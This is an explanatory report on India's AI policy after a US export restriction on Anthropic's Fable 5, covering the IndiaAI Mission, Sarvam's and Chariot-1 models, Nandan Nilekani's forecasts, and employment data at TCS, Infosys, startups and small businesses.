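S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, similarly said the country needed at least three or four trusted suppliers for important technologies. He also said American officials had assured India that they would not cut off access to AI once they had provided it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*.

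That assurance has an obvious weakness, because Krishnan had been meeting Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, but the June order came from the Commerce Department. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that such a letter doesn't need formal sign-off from the State Department, and that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. The Tribune reported that in later talks about Fable, India asked for clarity on the American rules and for safeguards against sudden interruptions.

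Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI or Google protects a customer if one company raises its prices or fails, but it doesn't help much if Washington restricts all three. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, therefore wants India to adopt smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. Once an Indian company has downloaded a model's weights, neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. They can block new versions, so the downloaded model would slowly go out of date, but it would still work for uses such as answering questions about crops.

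A reserve of this kind needs few chips. The imagined helpline of 100 million farmers, each asking one question a week, would have to generate about 165,000 tokens a second on average. If a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can generate 10,000 tokens a second with a small open-weight model, and traffic in the busiest hour is four times the average, the helpline would need about 66 servers, or some 530 chips, and perhaps a hundred more chips to process the questions. That is less than 2% of the roughly 38,000 chips in the Indian government's AI programme.

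A model trained in India would still run on foreign chips, so Nilekani's supporters can fairly say that training one would not make the country independent. But a ban on chip sales would take effect more slowly than a ban on a model. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, users lost access the same day. If it stopped chip sales to India, the chips already in Indian data centres would keep running for years, giving India time to look for other suppliers. Rajeev Srinivasan's standard, that India should be the country that "cannot be switched off", is within reach for public services, even though full self-sufficiency is not.

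### What Nilekani has said since June

Nilekani did not change his position after the withdrawal. In June, Outlook Business listed him among those who thought India should concentrate on applications, along with N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the Tata group, which includes TCS. Eight weeks after the order, Nilekani told the NCAER forum that infrastructure would become a commodity.

Nilekani came closest to addressing the question on 13 October, at the Bloomberg New Economy Forum in New Delhi. "You cannot bottle this technology," he said, according to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026). He expected many more chips, a huge number of companies and no single winner. He also said nobody could control "GPTs", by which he presumably meant general-purpose technologies, the economists' term for inventions such as electricity that spread into every industry.

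The events of June give Nilekani's argument some support. The models were back in 19 days, and Anthropic's own tests suggested that the ability that had alarmed the government was already widely available. But his argument has always been about companies, and he expects none of them to control the market. In June a government controlled two products, and more competition among American laboratories would not have stopped it. Reporters have not quoted him on the difference between corporate and government control, and this is the biggest gap in his published reply to the critics.

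Others with Nilekani's background drew the opposite conclusion. Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of 500 billion rupees a year, nearly five times the entire multi-year budget of the government's AI programme. Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, said the withdrawal showed India had to become self-reliant in technology, according to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*.

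### The argument about training costs

The dispute over whether India should train its own models was already two years old. In December 2024, Manish Gupta of Google Research India objected that Aadhaar had begun with foundations. Nilekani replied that a country with $50 billion had better things to spend it on than training models. Within weeks, $50 billion looked like much too high an estimate of what that training would cost.

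In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model it built R1 on, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, which would cost roughly $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, then said publicly that Nilekani was wrong to steer Indians away from learning to train models. He wanted India to build both models and applications. Srinivas admitted he had made the same mistake at Perplexity, which began by building on other companies' models because he assumed training was too expensive. He offered $1 million of his own money to a team that would try to train models in India.

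DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out salaries, earlier experiments and failed runs, so it did not prove that anyone could match the leading laboratories for that amount. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips. A developer also has to keep spending, because a competitive model may fall behind within months.

DeepSeek lowered the estimated cost of building a model that is good but not the best in the world. Nilekani had been willing to build a model for $50 million, and after DeepSeek that looked like a realistic budget for a capable one. His objection to building frontier models still applied, but by his own test India now had a reason to train a more modest one.

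The IT ministry invited proposals for Indian foundation models ten days after R1 came out and received 67, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The invitation came under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government had approved in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 103.7 billion rupees, then about $1.25 billion. Anthropic spent four times that amount in a single quarter of 2026 on computing capacity rented at short notice.

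The Mission's plan covers computing, data, talent, research, capital, algorithms and applications. Much of its money goes on processors. The government asked cloud and data-centre companies to reserve processors for Indian researchers and start-ups. This gave it access to 19,000 in early 2025, including 13,000 Nvidia H100s. The total had doubled to about 38,000 by June 2026.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, criticised this balance early on. It found that the Mission was in practice concentrating on hardware and, to some extent, models for Indian languages, while neglecting data, talent and research. Indian builders' lead in speech recognition comes mostly from recordings rather than chips, which supports the point about data.

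Bernstein objected that less than 20% of the Mission's budget went to building foundation models and much more went to imported hardware, according to a summary by Jindal Global University. A fifth of the budget is about 21 billion rupees, or $230 million at 90 rupees to the dollar, for all the selected teams. But the two categories overlap because the model builders train on the Mission's chips, so Bernstein's figure understates how much the government is helping them.

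In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build a model with 70 billion parameters that could reason and speak in several Indian languages. It picked three more companies soon afterwards and later expanded the list to twelve teams.

The government launched Chariot-1, one of the newest results of this effort, on 26 November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Its largest language model has about 11 billion parameters and its smallest 745 million, small enough for a phone. A companion model speaks English and ten Indian languages. Faisal (2026), in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*, calls the models India's first under the IndiaAI Mission, but Sarvam's came out nine months earlier. Chariot-1 does not rival Fable 5, but a small model that runs cheaply in Marathi is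 much closer to what Nilekani's farm and school services need.

### Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model

Sarvam announced its two main language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Both are mixture-of-experts models. The larger one has 128 specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It uses about 10 billion parameters per token, so it costs far less to run than it would if it used all 105 billion.

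In pretraining, the first stage of training, the 105-billion-parameter model learned to predict text from 12 trillion tokens, according to Sarvam AI. If a few of the model's experts process most of the tokens, the others learn little, so the engineers added an adjustment that spreads the tokens more evenly. They then trained the model on selected examples of questions and good answers. Sarvam AI says most public collections were full of easy, repetitive questions, so its staff generated artificial ones to fill the gaps. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

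Sarvam trained both models from scratch, whereas its earlier Sarvam-M adapted a model from the French company Mistral. It still relied on American technology. According to Nvidia, the training ran on more than 4,096 of its H100 chips in the data centres of Yotta, an Indian cloud company. Sarvam also used Nvidia's software for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Sarvam does not appear to have published the cost, but DeepSeek's figures allow a rough estimate. The computing needed for pretraining grows with the number of active parameters and with the number of tokens. DeepSeek's V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For Sarvam's model, the ratio is

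(10 ÷ 37) × (12 ÷ 14.8) ≈ 0.22.

At 22% of DeepSeek's $5.6 million, the final run would have cost a little over $1 million. The whole project cost far more. Renting 4,096 chips for six months at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million, before salaries and data. The total could still well be below the $50 million at which Nilekani said he would build a model himself.

It is hard to judge from Sarvam AI's test results how close its model is to Claude or GPT. The company describes the model as "within a narrow margin of frontier models" on a range of reasoning tests, but its main published comparison is with three open-weight models of roughly similar size, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-Next-80B from China and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All three had come out by September 2025, and none was a frontier model when Sarvam released its own. Keeping up with them was still a good result for a small company's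 first large model.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) evaluated both models in April and scored them higher than Sarvam-M, but it still described the United States and China as leading in model intelligence. The Next Web judged in June that Sarvam was not close to matching Fable 5.

There is even less evidence about use. Anyone can download the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, and in April Sarvam was also giving away access through its own service. That helps Indian developers but makes demand hard to measure, because people readily try free products. BasisPoint Insight's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Gets a Tailwind from Sarvam’s Round* observes that Sarvam's figures show adoption but don't establish that customers come back. A monthly count of paid requests to the language model, like NPCI's count of UPI payments, would settle much of the argument about whether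 India wants its own model.

### The trillion-parameter plan

Sarvam now wants to build a model nearly ten times as large. Pratyush Kumar, its other co-founder, said in May 2026 that the company would develop a trillion-parameter model within nine months, according to The Mainstream's *Sarvam AI plans India’s first 1-trillion-parameter AI model*. That deadline would fall around February 2027. In November Raghavan still described the launch as coming "soon". He said the model would handle coding, cybersecurity, biological molecules and 3D printing, which he considered too difficult for small models.

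Private investors are paying for much of this. In June, four days after the US order, Sarvam announced that it had raised $234 million, including $150 million from the Indian IT company HCLTech (Tarre, 2026, *HCLTech leads Sarvam's USD $150 million Series B close*). The deal valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. The company plans to spend the money on computing and on research for its next model.

Size alone will not make Sarvam's model competitive. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters and anyone can download it, so Indian buyers already have access to a large model that the US government cannot withdraw. Sarvam will have to offer something else, such as better performance in Indian languages or a contract that Indian courts can enforce. The defence ministry might also refuse to use a Chinese model such as Kimi, however well it scores.

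Coding and cybersecurity are sensible targets if the worry is another cut-off, because using an older model is the biggest disadvantage in those fields. The American labs also compete hardest and spend the most there. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at the venture capital firm Lightspeed, argued after the June order that talent and access to computing mattered more than capital. But a company with $234 million can hire good researchers and still be unable to rent as much computing power as Anthropic does.

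### Where government policy follows Nilekani

The government's advisers disagree about how India should develop AI. The finance ministry's Economic Survey for 2025–26 recommends a bottom-up strategy close to Nilekani's view, in which many organisations build smaller models and applications for particular sectors and share what they can. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser argues that dependence on foreign models limits India's ability to ensure transparency and pursue its own priorities, and it wants investment in Indian foundation models trained on more diverse data. *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), a paper from the government's Press Information Bureau, goes further and says India's rise as a digital power "now hinges" on building its own AI systems.

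The government's spending is a compromise between these positions. Bharat-VISTAAR and Bhashini are the kind of services Nilekani has in mind, and the Mission's small allocation for foundation models is consistent with his refusal to compete at the frontier. Unlike Nilekani, the government chooses national model builders and treats their work as a matter of sovereignty. Its spending on chips is closer to the advice he gave in December 2024 than to his August 2026 speech.

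ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, explores a similar layered "middle path" between autonomy and adapting what others have built. The difficulty with any such path is deciding which models deserve public money.

Michael Kremer of the World Bank concluded from India's monsoon forecasts that governments have an important role where a service does a lot of good but earns little. He was talking about applications, but the rule is useful for models too. Speech recognition in a small language such as Nyishi would help people who are unlikely ever to be a profitable market. A backup model for public helplines would earn nothing in a normal year and be valuable in a bad one. The case for subsidising a trillion-parameter coding model is weaker, because companies will pay for good coding tools and investors have already put up money to build one. The government could still justify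 the subsidy on national security grounds, but it would then need to show that the model is good enough for the intended security work.

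## Jobs at the large IT companies

Nilekani forecasts that large companies will be "net job losers", and India's IT industry is the obvious place to check this. TCS had 598,056 employees at the end of September 2026, and Infosys, which he chairs, had 332,542. Both have the formal structure that he thinks makes a company vulnerable, and both sell work that AI can increasingly do, such as writing and testing software. Both workforces grew slightly over the previous year, so the forecast has not come true at either company yet.

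### How dividing up work makes it easier to automate

Nilekani starts from how a large company organises work. At an IT company that runs a bank's support desk, one group may reset passwords, another read error logs and another approve changes. Each group follows a written procedure and keeps records of past cases. A manager can use those records to instruct an AI system, then test it on last year's cases before giving it new ones.

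Large companies can also turn saved time into fewer jobs more easily than small ones. Suppose software takes over 60% of every support worker's tasks. A team of ten then has enough work left for four people, and the company can move the other six or let them go. A shop whose only bookkeeper loses 60% of their tasks to software still needs that bookkeeper for the rest. Aiyar (2026), in *AI reads the pink slip. Politicians don't*, gives similar examples, with ten customer service agents becoming two and five bookkeepers becoming one controller, though these are illustrations, not measurements.

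Large companies can also better afford the fixed cost of connecting an advanced model to their own systems, according to a white paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, as reported by Deshmukh (2026) in *AI導入でインドの若手雇用に危機、IITマドラス校が白書で警鐘*. Smaller firms rely more on single-purpose or subsidised tools.

All of this concerns how many people a company needs for a given amount of work. A company that does the work more cheaply may also win more of it, so total employment will not necessarily fall.

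### What an IT services company sells

TCS and Infosys mostly sell their employees' time. An American bank that wants to replace its loan software pays for a team of engineers, either by the hour or at a fixed price based on the hours the job should take. Suppose a company has 100 engineers who each work 160 hours a month, bills clients for 85% of that time and charges $25 an hour. Its monthly revenue is

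100 × 160 × 0.85 × $25 = $340,000.

The 85% is realistic, since Infosys reported that rate, excluding trainees, in October 2025. The company in the example can't raise its rate much further, and competition limits what it can charge, so to double its revenue it has to hire roughly another 100 engineers. TCS grew this way in the decade to March 2022. Its yearly revenue rose from about $10 billion to $26 billion and its workforce from 239,000 to 592,000, so both became about two and a half times as large.

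This growth also depended on hiring graduates, because their salaries are low and a few experienced managers can supervise many of them. Each year some are promoted or leave, and new graduates replace them.

If AI lets the 100 engineers finish the same work in 30% fewer hours, a client paying by the hour pays $238,000 instead of $340,000. Under a fixed price, the company keeps the saving until the contract ends, when the client will probably ask for a discount. Infosys already faces this kind of pressure. Its chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, blamed lower prices on "competitive intensity and higher demand on productivity", according to *Infosys cuts FY27 revenue growth guidance to 1-2%, Q2 profit rises 6%* (Dhruvaraj, 2026).

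### Headcount since 2022

The table gives the two companies' employees worldwide, most of whom work in India, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| End of month | TCS | Infosys |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 592,000 | 314,000 |
| March 2023 | 615,000 | 343,000 |
| March 2024 | 602,000 | 317,000 |
| June 2025 | 613,000 | 324,000 |
| September 2025 | 593,000 | 332,000 |
| June 2026 | 594,000 | 328,000 |
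| September 2026 | 598,000 | 333,000 |

Whether these companies have gained or lost jobs overall depends on the starting date. Since March 2023, near the end of a hiring boom, they have together lost about 27,000 jobs, or 3%. In the year to September 2026, they gained about 5,000.

TCS's biggest drop in headcount came in 2025. It had 613,069 employees in June, according to TCS's *Tata Consultancy Services declares Q1 FY26 results* (2025), and almost 20,000 fewer three months later. Investywise's *Tata Consultancy Services Q2 FY26 Earnings Call Transcript* puts the severance cost at 11.35 billion rupees, and AlphaStreet reports that the restructuring affected over 12,000 employees. The chief executive, K. Krithivasan, attributed the cuts to a skills mismatch and denied that AI was the reason. The workforce had fallen to 584,519 by March 2026, according to TCS (2026).

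TCS's workforce then began to grow again. The company added 13,537 people between April and September 2026, and the September quarter was its third consecutive quarter of growth, according to Dhruvaraj (2026) in *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*. Aiyar's October description of TCS as a company that "has been shedding workforce" was therefore out of date.

Infosys gained more than 8,000 employees in the quarter when TCS made its largest cuts, and another 5,043 in the next, according to Infosys' *Strong Q3 Performance* (2026). It then lost about 9,000 in the first half of 2026 and regained half of them by September. If AI had been the main influence on headcount, headcounts at two similar companies with access to the same AI tools would probably have moved more closely together.

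A company can also hire many people while its headcount barely changes. Over the year to September 2026, 12.7% of Infosys's staff left voluntarily, down from 14.3% a year earlier, according to IANS's *Infosys posts flat PAT at Rs 7,823 crore, trims FY27 revenue growth* (2026). That is roughly 42,000 people, so Infosys had to hire at least that many to end the year with 551 more employees than it started with. It could therefore shrink quickly by replacing fewer of the people who leave, without dismissing anyone.

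The figures also exclude subcontractors, and TCS used more of them in the September quarter, both in India and abroad. A company's headcount can rise when it buys another firm, even though the purchase creates no jobs.

### Graduate hiring

Aiyar expects companies to freeze hiring before they cut staff, which would make graduate recruitment an earlier sign of AI's effect than headcount. Graduate recruitment has fallen steeply since the boom. In the year to March 2022, TCS hired about 100,000 graduates and Infosys about 85,000. Two years later, Infosys hired about 12,000.

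AI is an unlikely explanation for that collapse. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the tools of 2023 could suggest lines of code but could not reliably finish a programming job on their own. Infosys's graduate hiring has since recovered a little while the tools have improved. The company hired over 12,000 graduates in the six months to September 2025 and 8,000 in the September quarter of 2026, and it plans to hire about 20,000 in the year to March 2027.

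The evidence from TCS is more suggestive of an effect from AI. TCS took on about 42,000 graduates in the year to March 2025 but made only 25,000 offers at the start of the current year. In June 2026 its chairman, N. Chandrasekaran, acknowledged for the first time that TCS would hire less than in previous years, according to Mukherjee. He also expected the company to have as many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) as human employees in the foreseeable future.

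Chandrasekaran's statement is some of the best support for Nilekani's August forecast, because he heads the largest company the forecast concerns and links less hiring to AI. But hiring less does not necessarily mean employing fewer people, as TCS's growth since then shows. The number of agents is also hard to interpret without knowing what each one does, since a company can run thousands of copies of the same program.

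TCS is also still replacing experienced staff with beginners. By the end of September, 24,000 of this year's graduates had joined, but its total workforce had grown by only 13,537, so the rest of the workforce had shrunk by more than 10,000. Some of this is normal, because experienced people leave for better pay elsewhere, but TCS would be hiring far fewer graduates if AI were already replacing its most junior programmers.

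The American evidence on young workers is more worrying. Aiyar cites research on payroll records from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which found that employment of people aged 22–25 in occupations exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. American employers may have moved sooner because their junior staff cost several times as much as India's, which makes a tool that saves half a programmer's time worth much more to them.

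### AI or a weak market

Growth at these companies slowed well before AI could do much of their work. In October 2023, Infosys forecast growth of 1–2.5% for the year (*Highest ever large and mega deal wins with TCV of $7.7 billion*, 2023). Clients had cut back after spending heavily during the pandemic, and Infosys had tens of thousands of recent recruits it did not need. Its headcount fell by 26,000 in the year to March 2024, the largest fall in the table. Earlier over-hiring explains this fall much better than AI does.

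The forecast for the current year is much the same, at 1–2%. Infosys' *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%* (2026) put it at 1.5–3.5% in April 2026, and Infosys lowered it to 1.5–3% in July. Sanghrajka gave several reasons for the latest reduction, including less work from clients and lower prices. Revenue from retailers fell by 7.7% over the year and revenue from technology companies by 17.3%, while revenue from life sciences rose by 32.5%. Weak consumer spending could explain the fall in retail. Technology companies are among the heaviest users of AI coding tools, so the fall there may reflect work they now do themselves, but many have also been cutting other costs to pay for data centres.

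AI is bringing in new work too. It accounted for 10.5% of Infosys's revenue in the September quarter, up from 8.2% in the previous quarter, according to Infosys (2026). Total revenue rose from about 482 billion rupees to 492 billion, so AI revenue rose by roughly 12 billion while all other revenue fell by about 2 billion. Some of the AI revenue may be from ordinary work under a new label. AI revenue at TCS has passed $3 billion, according to *TCS Q2 profit rises 8% YoY, AI revenue crosses $3 billion* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). If that is a yearly rate, it is about a tenth of the company's revenue.

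Revenue is also growing with fewer added employees than before. Between the first quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue in dollars rose by about 14% at TCS and 19% at Infosys, while headcount rose by less than 1% at TCS and about 4% at Infosys, so each company earned around 14% more per employee. This increase is weak evidence of an effect of AI, because the 2022 workforces included many trainees who were not yet working for clients, and 14% over four years is no more than inflation in the United States, the companies' biggest market.

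TCS's latest figures show a faster change. Revenue in the June quarter of 2026 was $7,624 million, 2.7% more than a year earlier, with 3.1% fewer staff, according to TCS (2026), so revenue per employee rose 6%. AI may have contributed, as may the removal of managers in 2025 and the use of subcontractors. TCS (2026) also reported revenue growth of 13.9% in rupees, but that figure exaggerates the improvement because the rupee fell.

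Revenue per employee is a poor measure of AI's effect. If AI lets eight people do the work of ten and the client negotiates a 20% discount, the company earns the same amount per employee as before, although two jobs have gone. A better measure would be the number of people on a contract before and after renewal. TCS and Infosys have that information but do not include it in their quarterly results.

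Investors seem to expect AI to hurt these businesses. TCS shares fell 35.7% between the start of the year and 8 October, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). Yet the company had just recorded its highest yearly operating margin in four years, so investors were reacting to expected rather than current profits.

### Studies of the wider labour market

*India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed Indian study, gives no sign of a national loss of software jobs. It compares employment in 2018–19 and 2025 using the Periodic Labour Force Survey, the government's main household survey of work, and ranks occupations by two existing indices of AI exposure. One index uses people's ratings of how well AI matches the abilities a job requires, and the other uses ratings by people and GPT-4 of how much AI could speed up the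 job's tasks.

Software, database and network professionals, among the most exposed workers, gained 2.4 million jobs. That is more than twice the combined workforce of TCS and Infosys, so most of the increase must have happened elsewhere. Multinationals' own engineering offices in India probably account for a good part of it. Jobs could therefore disappear at the large IT companies while the total number of programmers employed in India keeps growing.

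Among wage jobs outside farming, growth was strongest in the least exposed fifth of occupations, such as construction labour and cleaning. These occupations' share of the working-age population rose by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, depending on the index. The most exposed fifth gained 0.6 points, and occupations with moderate exposure gained little or nothing. Median real pay rose by 22.6% for professionals but fell by about 20% for technicians and associate professionals, which Ahmed and colleagues suggest may partly reflect AI and other technologies.

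These results are weak evidence about generative AI because the comparison starts four years before ChatGPT and includes the hiring boom. Software employment could have risen sharply until 2022, then fallen, and still ended above its starting level. The indices also use American job descriptions, and, as Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge, exposure doesn't show whether a tool helps a worker or replaces her. The survey ended in December 2025, before the latest coding models were released.

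According to Mukherjee, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* found that in South Asia, multinationals and companies in global supply chains have cut recruitment more sharply than domestic firms. The report treats this as an early effect of generative AI. The finding fits Nilekani's forecast, since such companies tend to be large and well organised. But they also depend more on foreign customers, so weak American demand would produce the same pattern without any AI.

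Goldman Sachs expects India to lose fewer jobs to AI than other countries because so many Indians do physical work, but it considers services more exposed, according to Business Today's *AI may reshape Indian jobs, but physical work could offer some protection* (2026). Engineering graduates can take little reassurance from the national forecast, because the IT industry employs only about 1% of Indian workers and could shrink by a quarter with hardly any effect on total employment.

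The IIT Madras white paper focuses on those graduates. It offers a framework for thinking about tasks rather than a measurement of lost jobs, and it notes that Indian evidence is limited. Its main concern is that AI could take over the routine work that has served as training. A new employee who resets passwords, checks simple contracts and writes standard code gradually develops the judgement needed for a senior job. If AI does that work, companies could have beginners supervise it and correct its mistakes, or hire fewer beginners. The white paper does not predict which they will choose.

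A company that stops training beginners saves money at first but later has too few experienced people. Each company can hope to hire experienced people from a competitor, so the companies may all train too few beginners. Universities and the government therefore have reason to watch graduate hiring even while total employment is stable.

### "Net job losers" and "hogwash"

On 10 September 2026, Nilekani repeated his prediction that large companies would use AI to "reduce headcount", in Prokerala's wording. On 13 October, he seemed to reject that prediction for his own industry. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, had called AI a "slow-moving tsunami" that could remove demand for many workers. Nilekani dismissed fears that AI would wipe out Indian IT jobs as "hogwash" and "disaster marketing to suit the interests of large capital", Rediff reported.

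His reasons concern demand for IT companies rather than their staffing. He said a business that adopts AI has to rethink how it operates, which he called "root-and-branch surgery", and that companies such as Infosys were needed more than ever. IANS also reported that he expected them to get more work. According to Free Press Journal's *AI Will Not Destroy Jobs, India Can Lead Global AI Adoption* (2026), he argued that technology makes up only about 30% of a typical project, and governance, safeguards and business requirements make up the rest. EkStep gives the same share for its own AI projects. As AI takes over routine programming, he expects more work dealing with clients and helping them change.

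Nilekani's account of demand is plausible, and he has a point about the incentives of AI companies, which can raise money more easily if investors believe their products will replace millions of workers. His position at Infosys also gives him an incentive to reassure its clients, investors and recruits.

More work does not guarantee more jobs, because employment also depends on how many people each project needs:

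employment = amount of work × staff per unit of work.

If the technical 30% of a project takes 30% of its staff time and AI halves that part, staff per project falls by 15%. Infosys would then need about 18% more work to keep everyone employed (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). The company expects revenue to grow by only 1–2% this year. The amount of work can grow faster than revenue when prices fall, but Sanghrajka said volumes were soft too. AI may also reduce the other 70%, since it can draft policies, test plans and training material. A programmer whose task disappears will not necessarily be good at persuading a bank's managers to change how they work.

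Nilekani's two statements are therefore compatible if he means that IT companies will have plenty of work but need fewer people to do it. "Wipe out" is also a much stronger phrase than "net job losers". The statements conflict if he means that employment at Infosys will not fall, because in August he made no exception for IT companies, and his argument about fixed tasks applies to them at least as well as to a bank or a carmaker. He could defend an exception by arguing that banks and carmakers will hire Infosys to automate their work, so Infosys will gain some business while its clients lose jobs. Reports of the October speech don't include that argument.

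If Infosys took on no extra work, a 15% fall in staff per project would leave it with about 50,000 fewer jobs. At the current resignation rate, it could shrink by that much in about fourteen months just by not replacing people who leave. Infosys would then have fewer jobs overall but still employ more than 280,000 people, and both of Nilekani's statements would be true.

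## Jobs from startups and small businesses

If companies such as Infosys need fewer people, India will need other employers, and Nilekani expects them to be startups and small businesses. He told the NCAER forum that the number of startups would grow from 150,000 to a million by 2035, according to Rediff's *Nandan Nilekani On AI, Automation, And India's Future Job Market* (2026). That looks achievable, but even a million startups would supply only a small part of the jobs India needs. Small businesses are numerous enough to supply the rest, but most employ only the owner and perhaps a relative.

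### A million startups by 2035

Nilekani's forecast in "The Great Unlock" assumed growth of 20% a year. Starting from 150,000, nine years of that growth gives

150,000 × 1.2⁹ ≈ 774,000,

and ten years gives about 929,000. He first made the forecast when 2035 was roughly ten years away, so "a million" was a fair rounding. When he repeated it in August 2026, only nine years were left, and the same starting point would have required growth of 23.5% a year.

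But the starting point was out of date. The government had already recognised 180,683 startups by June 2025 (Outlook Business, *Govt-Recognised Startup Count Crosses 1.8 Lakh as on June 30*). By October 2026 the total was more than 262,000 (Free Press Journal, *India Recognises Over 2.62 Lakh Startups, Creates 25 Lakh Jobs*, 2026).

| Starting number | Growth per year | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
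| 150,000 | 20% | 9 | 774,000 |
| 150,000 | 20% | 10 | 929,000 |
| 150,000 | 23.5% | 9 | 1 million |
| 262,000 | 16% | 9 | 1 million |
| 262,000 | 20% | 9 | 1.35 million |

Growth of 16% a year from the newer count would be enough, and the recent rate has been about twice that. The Ministry of Commerce and Industry told Parliament that it had recognised 197,692 startups by the end of October 2025, up about a third in a year.

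Percentage growth usually slows as a total gets larger. The government recognised about 55,200 startups in the year to March 2026, a record. At that rate, the total would reach only about 759,000 in 2035. Reaching a million would take an average of 82,000 a year. News On AIR's *Over 55,000 startups recognised in 2025-26* (2026) gives a total of 223,000 at the end of March, so the government added about 39,000 in the next seven months, a yearly pace of roughly 67,000. That pace has to rise only a little more to reach Nilekani's million.

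### Closures and the ten-year limit

A recognised startup is a firm to which the government has granted that status, which can bring tax breaks and other incentives. According to TaxGuru (2026), the February 2026 rules require it to be a company, partnership or cooperative less than ten years old. Its yearly turnover cannot exceed 2 billion rupees, and its business must be innovative or able to grow quickly. The previous turnover limit was 1 billion rupees, so part of this year's growth in the number of recognised startups may come from the wider definition. The total also rises when the government recognises a firm that has already existed for years.

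The official total counts every firm the government has ever recognised, including those that have since closed. By the end of January 2026, 6,789 of 212,283 had closed, according to Deccan Herald (2026). That is 3.2%, which would be a remarkably low closure rate for young companies anywhere. Three months earlier the ministry had counted 6,385 closures, so about 400 firms closed in a quarter, an annual rate of less than 1%.

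This is because "closed" here means legally dissolved or struck off the company register. A founder who has stopped trading may leave the company on the register for years to avoid the paperwork. When the government made closing a company easier in 2026, the number of companies of all kinds leaving the register rose by 80%, according to Business Standard's *Compliance relief drives 80% surge in company strike-offs, shows data* (2026). More left in seven months than in any of the previous three full years. Many of those firms had presumably stopped operating long before.

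Most startups also lose their official status after ten years, though "deep tech" firms can keep it for up to 20. Apart from those firms, almost none of the 212,000 startups recognised by January 2026 will still qualify by the end of 2035. Suppose the official total grows by 20% a year from 262,000 and a tenth of all startups close each year. The total would reach 1.35 million in 2035, but only about 830,000 of the startups recognised after October 2026 would still be open. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody publishes the true rate. Nilekani could easily be right about the official count even if fewer than a million startups are still operating.

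### From startups to jobs

Recognised startups had reported creating more than 2.54 million jobs by late October 2026, or about ten per startup, according to IANS's *Startup India supports more than 2.5 lakh startups* (2026). At that ratio, a million startups would provide about 10 million jobs in 2035, 7.5 million more than now. That would be a gain of about 830,000 jobs a year over nine years.

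India's Economic Survey for 2023–24 estimated that the country needs about 7.85 million new non-farm jobs a year until 2030, so startups would provide roughly a tenth of them. Ghani (2025), in *How can India Create More Jobs?*, puts the need at 10–12 million jobs of all kinds a year.

The ratio of ten may also be too high for new startups. Between March and October 2026, the official figures rose by about 206,000 jobs and 39,000 startups, or about five jobs for each new startup, though some of those firms have barely begun to hire. However, the official figures cover only direct jobs. A food delivery company that employs 500 people may also provide work for 50,000 riders who are not counted as staff.

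India needs nearly 8 million new non-farm jobs a year, so Nilekani's "million companies employing one person each" would cover only six or seven weeks of that need. Meeting all of it with one-person firms would require nearly 8 million new firms a year, and India has recently been adding small firms at almost that rate.

### Eighty-seven million small businesses

India's statistics ministry, MoSPI, runs a yearly survey of businesses that are not registered as companies. It covers manufacturing, trade and services but not farming or construction, according to MoSPI's *Objective of Annual Survey of Unincorporated Sector Enterprises (ASUSE) 2025*. A typical business might be a tailor, a grocery shop or a phone repair stall. MoSPI (2026) estimated that there were 86.7 million such businesses in April–June 2026, or about 330 for every recognised startup. The number had risen by 7.3 million in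 a year.

The businesses had 137 million workers, an average of 1.6 each. Only 12.13% of the businesses had any hired workers, according to MoSPI. Owners made up 62.4% of the workforce and hired workers 22.8%. Most of the rest were unpaid family members.

Nearly all of the job growth in these businesses came from people working for themselves. Total employment rose by 8.4 million over the year. Based on the published shares, the number of working owners rose by about 8.1 million, while the number of hired workers fell slightly, from 31.3 million to 31.2 million.

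In the next quarter, July–September 2026, these businesses had 17% more workers than a year earlier, according to IANS's *India’s informal sector clocks 17 pc rise in employment in July-Sep* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *India’s unincorporated workforce grew mostly through owners* (2026) divides the increase into about 16 million owners, 4.1 million other workers and 1.6 million hired workers. Hired workers therefore accounted for about 7% of the rise.

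Quarterly figures are somewhat uncertain. Employment fell between the first and second quarters, mostly in rural areas, according to Business Standard's *Informal sector growth cools in June quarter as jobs, enterprises decline* (2026). It then jumped by 13 million in three months. Seasonal work and chance differences between samples could explain much of this swing. Few owners keep accounts, so the survey relies mainly on what they tell an interviewer about a single month. But the figures for both quarters show self-employment growing far faster than hiring.

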